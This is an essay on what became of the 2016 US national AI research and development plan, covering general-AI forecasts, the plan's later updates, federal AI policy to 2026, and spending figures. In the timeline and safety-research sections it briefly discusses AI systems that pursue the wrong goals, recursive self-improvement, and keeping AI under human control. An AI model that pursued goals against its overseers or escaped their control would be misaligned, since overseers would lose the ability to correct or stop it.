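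Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone that might show general AI approaching. One was solving a specific technical challenge, most often transfer learning, which means applying what a system has learned to new tasks. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish could then learn Chinese-to-French translation, or Russian poetry, much more quickly. Current language models have met this milestone, since they do all these things and developers can adapt them to quite different work. For instance, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes systems for predicting world events that usually consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through the research.

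The same models have met the second milestone, which was to use a single method for tasks that used to require several. Translation, programming and mathematical reasoning no longer need separate kinds of AI.

The remaining milestone was success at broader and less structured tasks, and AI has met that too for work done on a computer. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he judged that they were close and noted that they could solve important open problems in mathematics (de Neufville 2026). The subcommittee's example was a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Success at computer work does not show that AI can do this, because cleaning a house also requires a machine to handle unfamiliar objects.

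Holdren and Smith's cover letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would have broad intelligence comparable to or exceeding that of humans within 20 years, or by October 2036. The evidence inside the National Science and Technology Council's companion report was less clear. It cited a survey of AI researchers in which half thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The famous wrong predictions about AI had mostly been too optimistic, though. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

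Forecasters in 2026 disagree widely, partly because they define the goal differently.

| Forecast | What it concerns | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter, 2016 | Broad intelligence comparable to or above that of humans | Very unlikely by 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, at no more than five times the cost | Median year 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
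| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The slower forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), part of a series of surveys of the kind the subcommittee recommended. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that such AI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039. Together these imply a roughly 20 percent chance by 2039. Most of the panel would therefore still expect no such AI by then, as the cover letter did, though few people would call a 20 percent chance very unlikely.

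There is also reason to think the panel was too cautious. It forecast the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, testers reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The faster forecast is from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical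 rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Nine days later, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in Defense One that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027.

The cover letter's forecast has almost ten years left to run, but "very unlikely" is no longer a reasonable description of the odds. Lifland and colleagues were most alarmed by AI speeding up AI research. None of the 2016 milestones measured this, although the task force had named recursive self-improvement in Strategy 4. Publications and patents, which the subcommittee suggested as sources for forecasting, would be a poor way to detect such a speed-up inside a company.

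A short timeline also undermines the committee's case for almost identical policies. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align an AI that could replace their researchers, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

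## What became of the plan, 2017 to 2026

The companion report had recommended that the White House report on AI's economic effects by the end of 2016. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which the White House published that December, predicted that AI would raise productivity and change which skills employers wanted, with effects that would vary by industry, region and level of education. It also predicted that some people would lose their jobs in the short run, and possibly for longer, depending on how the government responded. It said that the jobs of drivers and cashiers, at least, would probably disappear or change.

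The White House said the evidence did not allow more specific predictions. AI might barely change existing trends, or it might cause a much larger shock. Since nobody could tell which places and industries would suffer most, the White House generally preferred policies for the whole economy, such as better training and help for workers between jobs. It also wanted the government to keep investing in AI, as the research plan did.

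This report is the clearest result of the October documents, because the White House described it as a follow-up to one of them. But the administration was only carrying out its own recommendation, and it left office the next month.

China's government published a national AI plan in July 2017, nine months after the American one. The timing is only weak evidence that China borrowed from the American plan, because both governments were reacting to the same advances in deep learning.

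### The 2019 update

The Trump administration kept the plan. In 2018 it asked the public how to update the plan, and on 11 February 2019 the president signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI research, improve access to data and computing, take the lead on technical standards and train the workforce. The 2016 plan had a strategy for each of these aims, though most governments interested in AI would have chosen similar ones.

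The 2016 plan's link to the 2019 update is much firmer. Wright (2019), in *White House Releases National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, reported that the update came out on 21 June and drew on the public comments. According to EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019), it kept all seven of the 2016 strategies, including safety and security, and added an eighth on partnerships between the government, universities, industry and allied countries. The National Science and Technology Council said it had built on the first plan, and that respondents considered every part still relevant but wanted more attention to trustworthy AI and to working with companies.

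New administrations seldom keep so much of a predecessor's strategy, but the endorsement is weaker evidence of the plan's quality than it seems. Many respondents were universities, non-profit organisations and technology companies, some of which stood to receive research money under the plan. The seven strategies were also broad enough that few people in the field would have wanted to remove one.

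### What agencies did with it

A visible result of the plan's first recommendation was the AI working group that the task force had suggested. By 2019 the group was helping to review the plan, according to MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs* (2019). The article lists the group, a Select Committee on AI, and the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI as bodies formed since the plan's release, but the subcommittee is older than the plan.

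The evidence that the plan changed what agencies studied is much weaker. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* presented agencies' work alongside the eight strategies of the 2019 update. The eighth strategy did not exist until June 2019, so agencies could not have followed it for most of that period. Agencies can sort existing projects under new headings without changing them, so such a list shows that the work fitted the plan but not that the plan prompted it.

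DARPA's explainable AI programme shows why it is hard to tell whether the plan led to later work. The programme fits Strategy 4 very well, but DARPA was already setting it up before the plan came out. John Launchbury of DARPA also sat on the task force, so ideas may have passed from the programme into the plan.

The plan had recommended a study of the AI workforce, and later administrations went further. Executive Order 13859 called for training as well as research, and in April 2025 President Trump created a task force on AI education by another order. Neither step shows that officials had first worked out how many AI researchers the country lacked, which the 2016 task force wanted to know.

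### The 2021 law and the 2023 update

Congress gave federal AI research a firmer legal basis in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the Act required OSTP to coordinate a national AI initiative, the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund AI research and education, and NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act also called for an annual report to Congress, where the public can now see what agencies spend.

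The Act led to a programme that closely resembles Strategy 5 of the plan, which called for shared data and test environments. The Act directed the NSF to set up a task force on a shared national resource for AI research, and the NSF launched a pilot in 2024. The pilot gives researchers data and computing power they could not otherwise afford. By August 2026 it had supported more than 600 research teams, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organisations, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The programme's documented origin is the Act, though the plan may have helped to make the idea respectable.

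The Biden administration published the third edition of the plan on 23 May 2023. NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) describes it as a mixture of relevant text from 2016 and 2019 and new material. Officials had reviewed the 2019 strategies, asked for comments again and found the strategies broadly valid. They added a ninth, on international collaboration in AI research. After two changes of president, the plan still included all seven of its original strategies, along with two new ones.

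### A successor that has not appeared

The second Trump administration wanted a more thorough revision. On 29 April 2025 it gave the public a month to suggest how to rewrite the 2023 edition so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader in AI", as recorded in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The new plan was to cover federal research for the next three to five years. In July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a much broader list of policies, called for the new research plan to be published.

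OSTP had apparently still not published the new plan by early December 2026. When the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee reviewed progress in January 2026, the only step it listed was the previous year's request for comments. On 20 August, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan, probably meaning this one. A week later, the Wilson Center finished checking the Action Plan's 103 recommendations. It found seven complete, 54 partly carried out, nine in progress and 33 impossible to verify from public information. Its review does not discuss the research plan, although it found that the administration had done best on recommendations that could be met by publishing a document.

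Meanwhile, the White House has set research priorities through its annual budget memoranda. Axios's *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that AI and quantum computing topped the list for the 2027 financial year. *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), by OSTP director Michael Kratsios and White House budget director Russell Vought, gave agencies their instructions for 2028.

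Kratsios and Vought's reasoning was similar to that of the 2016 task force. They wrote that the government's advantage lies in research with distant and widely shared benefits, and that agencies should fund AI work that industry is unlikely to do. But they put most emphasis on using AI to do other science. They told agencies to make a central priority of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. They also told agencies to build AI models for particular sciences, prepare data for them and connect AI to automated laboratories.

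The memorandum also requires agencies to describe their work on these priorities when they submit their budgets, which the plan did not.

### The strategies in 2026

Much of the plan's structure survives in how the government classifies AI research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the annual spending report to Congress, lists six areas of AI research in almost the same order as the plan's strategies.

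| Strategy | Closest area of AI research in the 2026 spending report |
|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Next-generation AI research |
| 2. Collaboration between people and AI | Collaboration between people and AI to raise productivity |
| 3. Ethical, legal and social effects | No separate area |
| 4. Safety and security | Security and resilience |
| 5. Shared data and test environments | Datasets, test environments and training resources |
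| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Standards, benchmarks and evaluation |
| 7. Research workforce | None under AI; a separate spending category covers education and the workforce |
| 8. Partnerships (added in 2019) | Partnerships for competitiveness |
| 9. International collaboration (added in 2023) | Part of partnerships |

The National Science and Technology Council cites the AI Action Plan as its guide and does not mention the research plan, so the only evidence for this inheritance is resemblance. But the resemblance is strong, and there is an obvious way the inheritance could have happened, since NITRD wrote the 2016 plan and also compiles the spending report.

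Strategy 3 has changed the most. In 2016 its first topic was fairness. By 2026 the nearest equivalent was a promise, under the heading of collaboration, to protect free speech and American values. The AI Action Plan also advised NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its risk framework. On the day the Action Plan came out, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

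### Safety research and general AI

Strategy 4 remained a federal priority in both updates, but officials later began to describe its subject differently. The AI Action Plan called for the next research plan to prioritize "fundamental advancements" in interpretability, control and robustness, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

Interpretability is close to what the task force called explainability. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee described control as keeping AI systems under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. Control covers part of what worried the 2016 task force, since people need to be able to stop a system that pursues the wrong goal. The committee's account of robustness is narrower, because it leaves out systems that fail without being attacked.

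The spending report has a similar emphasis. Under security and resilience, the National Science and Technology Council lists research to make AI easier to interpret, control and steer, and defences against cyberattacks and manipulated models. It does not list value alignment or self-improving AI, the two subjects of the plan's short passage on long-term risk. Some of the listed research could still help with both. For example, researchers who can see what a neural network is computing have a better chance of noticing that it has learned the wrong goal. But in 2016 agencies could cite a sentence in a national plan calling for exactly this work, and in 2026 they can cite only a broader heading.

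Testing has received more institutional support. The Biden administration founded an AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023. In June 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By August 2026 it had published assessments of several Chinese models, one of them jointly with its British counterpart. The Wilson Center noted that the public record did not yet show how agencies were using the results. The plan had called for similar testing under Strategies 4 and 6, but may not have led to this work.

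The 2016 companion report advised that concerns about general AI should have little effect on policy at the time. The White House now treats general AI as a possible source of strategic surprise. Its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) says that approaching or achieving general AI could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". The White House's main response is for the United States to develop the technology first.

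This answer addresses the danger that a rival develops advanced AI first. It does little about the danger described in Strategy 4, that a system's goals might be wrong, since an American system could have the same fault. The White House also ruled out halting technological progress as a way to prepare, three months before Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause. It accepts that mutual restraint between rivals can serve American interests, but its examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space.

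### Federal spending

Spending on AI research has risen a great deal since the plan, but changes in definition make the increase hard to measure. The 2015 and 2016 figures come from the 2016 documents and cover unclassified research in AI-related technologies. The later figures combine two amounts that the National Science and Technology Council reports separately: research that agencies classify mainly as AI, and the AI-related share of their other computing research, such as robotics or data analysis.

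| Year | Mainly AI | AI share of other computing research | Total | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | $1.1 billion | Reported spending |
| 2016 | – | – | $1.2 billion | Preliminary estimate |
| 2024 | $2.24 billion | $1.67 billion | $3.91 billion | Final budget |
| 2025 | $2.36 billion | $1.83 billion | $4.19 billion | Estimate from enacted budgets |
| 2026 | $1.83 billion | $0.99 billion | $2.82 billion | President's request |

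If the 2015 figure covered only research that was mainly about AI, spending had roughly doubled by 2024, without adjusting for inflation. If it was as broad as the later totals, spending had risen about three and a half times. This evidence does not show that the plan caused the growth. The task force did not propose a sum, and the spread of large language models in those years would have attracted federal money anyway.

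Much of the total also pays for work other than the fundamental AI research that the plan emphasised. The National Institutes of Health accounted for almost a third of the total in 2024, and more than three quarters of its share went to AI-related work within other kinds of computing research, especially data analysis.

The president's 2026 request for AI research was about a third lower than estimated spending in 2025. It would have reduced other computing research by a similar proportion, leaving AI at about 36 percent of NITRD's total. But the NSF's AI research would have been cut by 42 percent, from $890 million to $517 million. The NSF supports the kind of university research that the 2016 task force thought companies would neglect.

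Actual agency spending can differ from the request because Congress sets the final budget. The National Science and Technology Council said the figures were lower partly because of savings and partly because actual spending in high-priority fields tends to exceed requests. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). On the same day, the president's senior science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

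None of these figures shows how much money went to AI safety, which has been one of the government's priorities for AI research since 2016. The spending report, the government's main public account of that research, divides the money by agency and by type of computing but gives no amount for security and resilience. NIST, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models, had about $56 million for AI research in 2025, or 1.3 percent of the total. Safety's share could be higher or lower than that, because NIST's money covers AI research of all kinds and other agencies also pay for safety research.
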